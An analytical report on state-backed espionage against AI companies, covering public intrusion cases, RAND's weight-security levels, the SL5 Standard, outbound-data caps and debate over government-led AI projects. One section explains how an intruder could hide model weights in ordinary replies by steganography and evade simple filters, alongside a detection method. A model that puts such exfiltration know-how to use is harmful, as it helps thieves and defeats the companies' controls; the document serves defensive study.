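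Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later. The hackers had taken emails and attachments from senior leaders and from staff in the security, legal and other departments. They seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft said at first that it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code, customers' systems or AI systems.

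In March the company said that the hackers had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. In April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the hackers had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, and ordered those agencies to check whether the correspondence exposed any passwords. Microsoft has not reported the loss of any AI model.

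The attribution to Russia is strong, though no court has tested it. Microsoft named a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The American and British governments had identified that group as part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, in April 2021, when they blamed it for the breach of the software company SolarWinds. CISA's order also described the hackers as Russian state-sponsored. The hackers' interest in Microsoft's files on them suggests conventional espionage, and no public evidence suggests that they chose the company for its AI.

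### SweetSpecter

In May 2024 the security firm Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against AI specialists in American companies, universities and government. It found fewer than ten targets, all apparently tied to one leading AI organisation, which it did not name. In October OpenAI disclosed that the group behind the campaign, known as SweetSpecter, had sent phishing emails to its employees.

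The senders posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a compressed file. Opening its contents would have displayed a document listing error messages while secretly installing a program called SugarGh0st RAT. A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets its operator run commands on the victim's computer, take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, and it reported no loss. The group had also written to personal addresses, which a company's filters do not protect.

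OpenAI learned of the campaign from a source it described only as credible. It then warned the employees it thought were targets and banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group.

OpenAI described SweetSpecter as a "suspected China-based adversary", a phrase that gives the group's suspected location but doesn't identify a sponsor. Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, but would not tie the campaign to a particular state's aims with high confidence. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program whose source code has been public for years, so having it is weak evidence of state backing. In 2023, however, Cisco researchers found SugarGh0st being used to target Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, which is a more likely target for a government than for a business. "State-linked" is therefore a reasonable label, but the evidence is too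 weak to support "state-sponsored".

### Why public cases may undercount

Of the four cases, only the Microsoft intrusion has a well-established state sponsor, and none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The list may be incomplete because American companies often have no duty to disclose such a theft. State data-breach laws protect personal information, so they don't cover a stolen training method. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Microsoft reported its breach under that rule, which did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private at the time.

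Companies also have reasons to stay quiet. News of a break-in can alarm customers and embarrass executives, and a prosecution lets defence lawyers challenge the victim's claims in open court. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents were not trade secrets. OpenAI kept the forum breach secret for more than a year, and the public learned of it only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

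Some victims do not know they have lost anything. Google had logged Ding's uploads but did not discover them until it had another reason to look. In June 2023 the State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed that hackers linked to China were reading American officials' email in Microsoft's cloud.

But the public record would look the same if there had been no other thefts. The experts who told RAND that most of the best-resourced state attacks never become public were describing such attacks in general, not thefts from AI companies specifically. Their experience makes it plausible that some attacks remain secret, but it can't tell us how many targeted AI companies or whether any succeeded.

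Public cases can also make the threat from states look larger than the evidence supports. After Ding's conviction, a senior FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". A count of state-backed thefts in January 2026 would have included his case, but by late August a judge had found the evidence insufficient.

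## Since 2024: Whether model weights can be kept from a state

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there were no known confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no company or government appears to have confirmed one since. The closest precedents are two leaks that RAND cites. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online after the company shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required a break-in or has a known link to a state.

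RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out how strong defences against a state would have to be, but it can't show whether any thefts have gone undetected.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They then sorted attacks into five classes by the skill and money behind each operation. A state can appear in more than one class, depending on how much it commits to each target.

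The weakest class consists of amateurs, along with experienced hackers who attack at random. The second consists of professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular victim in mind. In the third class, RAND groups well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, because stopping any of them costs about the same.

States dominate the top two classes. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that those countries give top priority.

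The report divides its 38 techniques for stealing weights into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
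- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts scored how feasible each technique would be for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. They judged eight techniques feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. The scores are opinions, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers.

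### From SL1 to SL5

RAND's security levels correspond to the five classes. A system at SL1 can probably stop the weakest class, and each higher level adds protection against the next.

SL1 is the security a company gets from modern software and a reputable cloud provider. It includes regular updates, basic security training and logins that require more than a password. RAND considers it adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

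At SL2, a company follows the industry's best practices throughout. It keeps weights only on servers and encrypts them whenever it moves them. It also logs every sensitive action and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. Linwei Ding, for example, had legitimate access to the Google files he copied.

Under SL3, a company assumes that the attacker may be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also sets up decoys to expose intruders. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so the failure of one does not expose them.

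A company at SL4 no longer relies on software to enforce its most important rules, because states hold many zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave. Weights stay encrypted in memory through confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. At this level, the company also needs four independent layers of security. It bans personal devices near the equipment, vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

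SL5 requires eight layers of security. Except when the model is in production use, its weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware and software must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and executives must have personal protection. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. By definition, even a system that met SL5 could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

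The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide rather than a formal standard, so a company that meets every measure listed for a level may still be easier to steal from than that level suggests.

### What RAND recommended

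RAND named eight urgent steps, most of which it thought companies could complete within about a year. It told them to write a security plan aimed at the theft of weights, gather all copies onto a few closely watched systems and give fewer people access. It also told them to make weights harder to copy through the software people use to access a model, run insider-threat programmes, build several layers of defence and hire outside testers who can simulate realistic attacks. The eighth step, confidential computing, was the hardest but had strong industry support. According to RAND, frontier companies had not yet fully carried out these measures.

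The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

Protection against the strongest attackers would take longer, perhaps five years. RAND recommended starting early on physical limits to outbound data, isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that would let people query a model without exposing its weights. It doubted that companies would begin this work without pressure.

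### The SL5 Standard

Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned RAND's highest security level into a draft set of requirements. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft, was founded in March 2025 and consulted about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a disclaimer that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

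The standard assumes the same attacker as RAND's top level, about 1,000 specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Their skills are years ahead of published research, and a state backs them with infrastructure and access built up over decades. The standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company's best model might be worth more for developing its successors than for serving customers, and a rival state would have a strong reason to steal it or sabotage the research.

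The standard covers more than RAND's report did. Besides the weights of any model the company judges dangerous or valuable enough, it covers the research and software that would help a rival build something similar. It also covers the data that goes into the model, which an attacker might poison, and the model's outputs, which a rival might use for distillation. It is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

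Its central measure is an air gap, which means the protected network has no connection to any outside network. This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the machines that train or run the protected model. Only approved code with a valid digital signature can run in an enclave. Researchers can still experiment quickly in the wider isolated network, but code must pass testing before it can run in an enclave.

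Each enclave has to be inside a single building. Large data transfers between enclaves are made on encrypted disks, under guard, because the authors are unsure whether even two encryption devices in a row would protect a long-distance connection from a state. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres.

The buildings follow the specifications American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Staff enter through double doors that trap anyone trying to follow them in. No wireless devices, cameras or microphones are allowed inside, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

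The standard also requires AI chips to be able to deny the host computer access to their memory, encrypt the data they exchange with each other and resist physical tampering. Existing chips do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, depends on a protected part of the host's main processor to isolate its memory, and its commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they buy the chips.

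Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring for staff. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company also interviews employees in the top two tiers and their references, and it rechecks employees in the highest tier every 13 months. Two authorised people, at least one of them from the highest tier, must approve any operation on the weights.

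The least developed part of the standard deals with data from outside the company. The company must hold training data, code and prompts in a separate area while it screens them for hidden attacks. But the standard acknowledges that the best available detection methods don't work against sophisticated attackers, and it calls for more research.

The draft is a plan and does not describe any company's present security. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could be ready by 2028 or 2029 and then activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. SL5 also has a large commercial cost, because a company can't sell public access to a model from inside an air-gapped network. It could put another copy on a public system, but RAND warned that attackers can steal the less protected copy.

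A more recent design may narrow this gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running finished models, with strictly separated systems and devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND says it could be built today with proven technology. However, its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, so it suits military or emergency use better than a popular chatbot.

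### How long a theft would take

Limits on outbound data can slow the theft of model weights because frontier models are large. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The time needed to transfer it is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

| What leaves | Outbound speed | Time needed |
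|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2.1 terabytes | 10 gigabits a second | about 28 minutes |
| Full file, 2.1 terabytes | 1 megabyte a second | about 24 days |
| Compressed copy at half a byte per parameter, 525 gigabytes | 1 megabyte a second | about 6 days |
| Full file, 2.1 terabytes | 33 kilobytes a second | about 2 years |

A theft that takes 28 minutes might be over before anyone has read the first alert, while one that takes 24 days gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing unusual traffic and cutting the connection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on transfer speed, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit. They have not chosen a speed, which would depend on the model's size and the attackers a company expects. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, but did not publish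 the figure.

But 24 days is a short wait in an operation that lasts years. If nobody notices the theft, a cap of 1 megabyte a second only delays it, and the thief can shorten the delay by compressing the weights, with some loss of quality in the model. The cap also has to apply to all exits together. If each exit had its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, an intruder using ten of them could remove the full file in less than two and a half days.

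A tighter cap interferes with ordinary business. A limit of one megabyte a second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, while companies that serve models to the public often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres daily. RAND's experts heatedly debated limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A company that uses its model only for internal research can accept a much lower limit than one with millions of customers.

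Almost any cap on outgoing data still lets small secrets through. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief can send out a 50-kilobyte description of a training method in a twentieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away some methods. Someone can also bypass the network by carrying stolen weights out on a disk. A cap also doesn't prevent distillation, which uses answers that the company sends out on purpose, or sabotage, which changes the model without removing it.

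### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the server running a public model can hide pieces of the weights in its replies through steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. If the model could equally well write "big" or "large" at some point, the intruder can make one word stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice posing as a customer can then collect the replies and reassemble the weights. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording, so a careful intruder can evade them.

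*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this by checking how the server chose each word of the model's output. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the company knows the seed, a second server can repeat the calculation and determine which token the first should have picked.

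The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between chips occasionally change which token is chosen, even without tampering. The second server therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from an untampered run, and flags replies that deviate too far. An intruder can avoid detection only by hiding data within the small variation that rounding errors would produce anyway. The check takes less computing time than writing the reply, because a model can process a finished text all at once rather than token by token.

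The researchers tested their method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity for hidden data usable, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through its replies would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a large difference for a service that sends millions of replies.

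Combined with an outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second, the method could stretch the 24 days in the earlier example to about 13 years. This assumes that all the outgoing traffic consists of model replies, that the 200-fold slowdown holds for a model 35 times larger than any the researchers tested, and that the intruder has not taken over the second server and cannot find another way to get the weights out.

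Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5. They don't claim that it would stop a top-priority state operation by itself.

### What companies promise

Companies publish policies on how they will protect their models as the models become more dangerous. They revise these policies often, so each promise below applies to the version named.

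Anthropic was the most specific about which attackers its security was meant to stop. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard intended to stop most attempts by criminal gangs, political hackers and corporate spies to steal model weights. The standard also covered state-sponsored hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor did it cover about ten other groups with similar resources. Shortly before the release, Anthropic also excluded insiders who had extensive access to systems that handled weights or who worked for a state.

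Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by arguing that the model should not greatly increase their ability to do harm. That may be fair for weapons, since a capable state already has its own weapons scientists. But a rival state is more likely to want a stolen model for its commercial or strategic value, which the argument does not address.

Google's framework of September 2025 used RAND's levels. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly sped up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It did not recommend SL5 at any threshold, although Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 standard mainly for companies approaching such automation.

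xAI's framework of August 2025 claimed enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out states altogether. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required strong security controls for its more dangerous models and described several types, but did not commit the company to any of RAND's levels.

None of the companies promised in these policies to withstand a state that made it a top-priority target. Even the narrower promises are hard for outsiders to check, because the companies mostly assess their own security. In a study of how sectors such as nuclear power and health care enforce security rules, RAND found that an effective system needs capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. A company's own policy can set requirements, but it can't provide an independent inspector or penalties for violations.

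### What a company can do alone, and where it needs a government

A company can take most of the SL5 measures without a government's permission. It can disconnect a network, build enclaves, limit outbound data and check its model's replies. It can cut the number of people with access and require two of them to approve each sensitive action. It can even build to the intelligence agencies' specifications and have its own security chief certify the result, though Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this provides. The main obstacles are money, slower research and lost sales.

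AI companies depend mostly on Nvidia and its competitors to design more secure chips, though they can press for security features through their orders. They need the government more for assurance that nobody has tampered with the chips during manufacture. The US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme accredits secure suppliers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. The same restriction applies to encryption devices that the NSA certifies to its highest standard. Thiergart and colleagues suggest replacing each of these devices with two commercial ones from different suppliers, one behind the other.

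Vetting is harder to replace. A company can check an applicant's criminal record and telephone former employers, but it has no right to search classified files for contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government or new legislation. The problem is just as serious for algorithmic secrets, since a vetted employee can memorize a method and take it outside the company.

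Governments' third advantage is threat intelligence. A company can study attacks on its own systems, exchange warnings with competitors and hire people who have faced state hackers. But it can't prepare well for a technique that only intelligence agencies know about. An agency could warn a company about such a technique, as the NSA reportedly agreed to do for Google in 2010, though it might prefer to keep the technique secret for its own use.

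Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, to secure American AI systems against threats that include sophisticated state hackers. The proposal fits the technical evidence, because companies cannot reach SL5 with private resources alone. But the policies that companies published in 2025 stopped short of SL5, and the companies could do much of what they promised without the state. The technical need for a government therefore explains less about their conduct than it would if they had already committed to stopping the strongest attackers.

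Some of the best protections are open only to government contractors, so a company might seek a defence contract for security as well as revenue, which makes its motives harder to separate. The contract's terms may be better evidence of motive than the fact that it exists, because a company worried about theft would want vetting, threat briefings and access to trusted suppliers, while one interested mainly in sales could do without them.

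## 2024–2025: The argument that AI companies need the state's protection

On June 4, 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where AI was heading. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be directing the most advanced AI research. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies was fairly likely to help trigger the change. Over the next year, others made related arguments, including the head of Anthropic. The reasoning has four steps:

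- Advanced AI will decide which countries are powerful.
- Rival states will therefore spend heavily to steal it.
- No company can keep out a determined state.
- The government must therefore help protect the companies or take charge of their work.

### AI and national power

Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do knowledge work at least as well as people, was plausible by 2027. He thought superintelligence, which would be much smarter than any human, could follow soon after. In his view, a lead of a few months in AI could then decide a war, and the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

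Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion. On the podcast ChinaTalk, he asked listeners to imagine a new country of ten million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that whoever dominates AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". In a submission to the White House that month, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems this capable could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

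These forecasts may be wrong, and the forecasters have something to gain from them. Amodei put his own confidence at 70 or 80 per cent and admitted he might be "high on my own supply". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's date for AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes the promise of imminent AGI as central to how AI companies attract investment.

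A financial interest does not make a forecast false, though. The strongest reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that defences against a state take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI add that the country would still use new data centres and chip factories if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. That is a fair point about buildings but not about restrictions on staff, because years of monitoring researchers' phones and travel would have little value if there were nothing exceptional to protect.

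### How much rivals have already taken

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued that companies must protect algorithmic secrets years before they need to protect model weights from a state. He thought a thief would gain little from GPT-4's weights, but that researchers were already working out the methods that would produce AGI. He expected methods to keep improving at close to their past rate, which would make a two-year lead worth a tenfold increase in computing power and a four-year lead worth a hundredfold increase. He estimated that US export controls only tripled Chinese companies' computing costs, so leaked methods could easily cancel the effect of the controls.

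In his worst case, China steals the weights of a model that can automate AI research and uses the model to build a better one. The American lead would then disappear, even if China had been far behind.

Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful spy would not announce the theft and the company might not know about it.

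Harris and Harris (2025) went further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and AI company staff, most of whom they do not name. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience gave them the same assessment. In an earlier investigation, company insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

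The public cases they cite do not support that last claim. Those cases are the phishing of OpenAI's staff, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key, intrusions at broadband providers and the theft of training data. None is a theft of model weights, so the most serious allegation still depends on anonymous sources.

One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that one flaw could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and that another would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said that security staff and managers knew about both but left them unfixed for months. He did not claim that a theft had happened.

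We would expect sources to be anonymous even if every allegation were true, because employees can lose their jobs for talking and intelligence officers cannot discuss classified cases. Harris and Harris also print some disagreement. When they wrote that most executives underestimate foreign spies, a former OpenAI researcher replied that his guess was that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and did not care. But anonymous claims are still hard to check, and readers could easily mistake several people repeating the same industry rumour for independent witnesses.

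Amodei's wording was more careful because it separated attempted theft from successful theft. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and said "they may be succeeding", but he named no incident in that answer.

### Whether the secrets can be kept

Valuable ideas can be very hard to protect because they also spread without spies, through published papers, gossip and job moves. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain to another, in a ten-minute conversation, a method that makes training ten times more efficient.

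A rival may be able to catch up without stealing secrets. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step the United States could prevent China from reproducing. One candidate is the software that helps a model plan and carry out a task, but the author's start-up built an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. DeepSeek published the techniques that made its V3 model cheap to train. Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, an assessment that weakens the assumption that American methods are years ahead.

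Aschenbrenner replies that some companies do keep small, valuable secrets. People at quantitative trading firms told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. He thinks only dozens of people at each AI company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, few enough to vet and monitor closely. The comparison is a good one, but those firms protect themselves mainly from competitors, and do so without a government project. Their example is better evidence that AI companies could improve their own security than that they need the state to take over.

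He also cites a precedent from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could moderate a nuclear chain reaction, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

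The episode shows that secrecy can matter a great deal when a rival makes a mistake. It is a weaker guide to a field in which several companies in both countries test similar ideas and can usually tell from a finished model that something worked. Secrecy there is more likely to delay a rival than to stop it for good.

### What a government could add

Aschenbrenner accepts that AI companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage on their own, and he criticises them for not trying harder. But he thinks they would fail against China's intelligence services if those services made AI their highest priority. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that China would still probably be able to steal the weights even after a private crash programme. The expert thought reducing China's chances below 10 per cent would take something close to a government project.

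A government has vetting powers and threat intelligence that companies lack. It can also imprison people who leak and require every company to accept the same security delays. Without that requirement, a company that slows its research by 10 per cent to improve security may fall behind a less careful competitor, even if the country would be better off with both secure.

Harris and Harris add that the law bars American agencies from spying on American companies but does not restrain Chinese agencies. China's government might therefore know more about an American company's latest work than the American government does.

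Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA, and the agency also lost a hacking tool that was later used in WannaCry. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but says that no one else has the necessary powers and expertise. That is a strong argument for giving companies access to government help, but a weaker one for putting all the research into one government-run project, which would also give spies a single target.

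The proponents want different things from the government. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for companies and intelligence agencies to share warnings, and for faster security clearances for industry staff. It also wanted federal standards for confidential computing and AI data centre security. It argued that the theft of one frontier model could badly damage the export control system, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy.

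In the same submission, Anthropic urged the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. This would have created a large market for Anthropic and its competitors. The two requests don't conflict, but the second suggests that fear was not the company's only motive. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic later said that many recommendations in the White House's plan reflected its submission.

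Harris and Harris propose a public-private project, probably under the Department of Energy. Companies would do the research, investors would earn returns from models that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day.

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The idea of a national project soon reached Congress. In its 2024 report, quoted by the Middle East Institute, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. After Anthropic released its Mythos model, the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) called for a new form of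 partnership between government and industry.

### What secrecy costs

Strict security slows research, because people wait for approvals and cannot freely share what they find. Aschenbrenner answers that it is better to keep 90 per cent of the country's progress than to have everything stolen and keep none of the advantage. His comparison assumes that the alternative to strict security is total loss. If companies were losing 5 per cent of their advantage to theft, security measures that reduced that advantage by 10 per cent would leave them worse off. His argument therefore depends on how much rivals are stealing, the least certain part of his case.

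Secrecy can also hide safety problems. Dozens of people in companies and government told Harris and Harris that the companies filter what officials learn. Government teams said they could not speak to the technical staff, and researchers said their employers would not let them raise concerns. A classified project would also shut out most academics and journalists.

Harris and Harris therefore want overseers to talk directly to researchers, who would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. Aschenbrenner adds that secrecy can make AI safer, because a country can pause for safety work if it leads by a year or two, but not by a month or two. Both replies are partly convincing, but overseers who belong to the project are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny because they also want it to succeed.

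The effect on foreign-born researchers could be more damaging. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the research staff at leading American AI companies come from abroad, and many are Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said China's Ministry of State Security pressures people through their relatives in China, first by restricting healthcare or careers and eventually by imprisoning the relatives. They said it also targets American citizens of Chinese origin.

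That pressure is a reason to protect researchers as well as to watch them, and it is weak evidence of how many have passed on secrets. As one illustration, the report gives a former official's story that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they could not complete compulsory check-ins. The official heard it from counterintelligence staff, who heard it from someone working in a student dormitory. A company that excluded Chinese researchers on evidence like this would lose talent without knowing how much theft it had prevented, and the researchers it rejected might take their skills to a Chinese competitor.

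Harris and Harris want faster vetting and a large expansion of Limited Access Authorization, which helps national laboratories employ foreign specialists. They do not propose a blanket ban. Their proposal answers much of the objection if vetting looks at each person's circumstances, but vetting that treats Chinese ancestry as a warning sign will repeat the problem that discredited the China Initiative.

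### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its argument on the possibility that a rival could disable a powerful AI it cannot steal. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because sabotage is relatively easy, the paper argues, a state that expects it has less reason to try. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Alongside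 deterrence, the paper recommends keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a state's economy and armed forces.

Harris and Harris offer some evidence that sabotage is easy. A former special forces operator who toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with them said an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

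Harris and Harris draw the opposite lesson from it, however. If a company in a race lost its best-protected data centre, it would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where spies could reach the weights more easily. They therefore want data centres strong enough that only an attack big enough to trace could succeed. The United States could then deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

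Protecting AI projects conflicts with deterring a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also warns of military escalation and doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently. It still considers deterrence a promising strategy because the threat of sabotage slows both sides instead of speeding them up, as racing does.

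A government could try to prevent theft while leaving its data centres open to sabotage, but many of the measures that keep thieves out of a network also keep out saboteurs. Deterrence also requires each side to know when the other is close to a breakthrough, which would give states another reason to spy on AI companies.

### Whether talk of theft feeds the race

In political theory, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify extraordinary measures. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses him of doing this while claiming only to predict events. Drawing on work by Nathan Sears, it argues that twentieth-century governments repeatedly failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they treated those threats as problems of national defence. If American officials believe that a race with China is inevitable, they will prepare for one, and China will respond.

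Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim describes what will happen, and that the government will become involved whether anyone likes it or not. Harris and Harris say the race has already begun. They cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in AI infrastructure and doubt that China could be pushing much harder.

But Aschenbrenner had written a year earlier that China's leaders probably did not yet grasp the importance of AGI, which gave American companies time to improve their security. If he was right, a very public American crash programme could have convinced them. Harris and Harris themselves accept that a national project would invite China to speed up its own. The objection is therefore a serious one against a new Manhattan Project, but much weaker against fixing software flaws or sharing intelligence with companies, which Beijing might not even notice.

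### Which premises the conclusion needs

The case for limited government help requires only that foreign states target AI companies, as the phishing of OpenAI's staff suggests, and that intelligence agencies know things about those states that companies cannot find out themselves. Both would be true even if AI were simply a valuable technology, like jet engines, so the case doesn't depend on AGI.

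The case for putting the government in charge depends heavily on the claim that AI will soon decide national power. If it won't, a state has less reason to mount its most expensive kind of operation against a company, and the United States has too little to gain to justify the harm to research, staff and outside scrutiny. The case also requires that companies would remain too vulnerable even with government help, and that a government project would be safer. The main evidence for this is the judgement of experts, often anonymous, about a kind of project nobody has tried.

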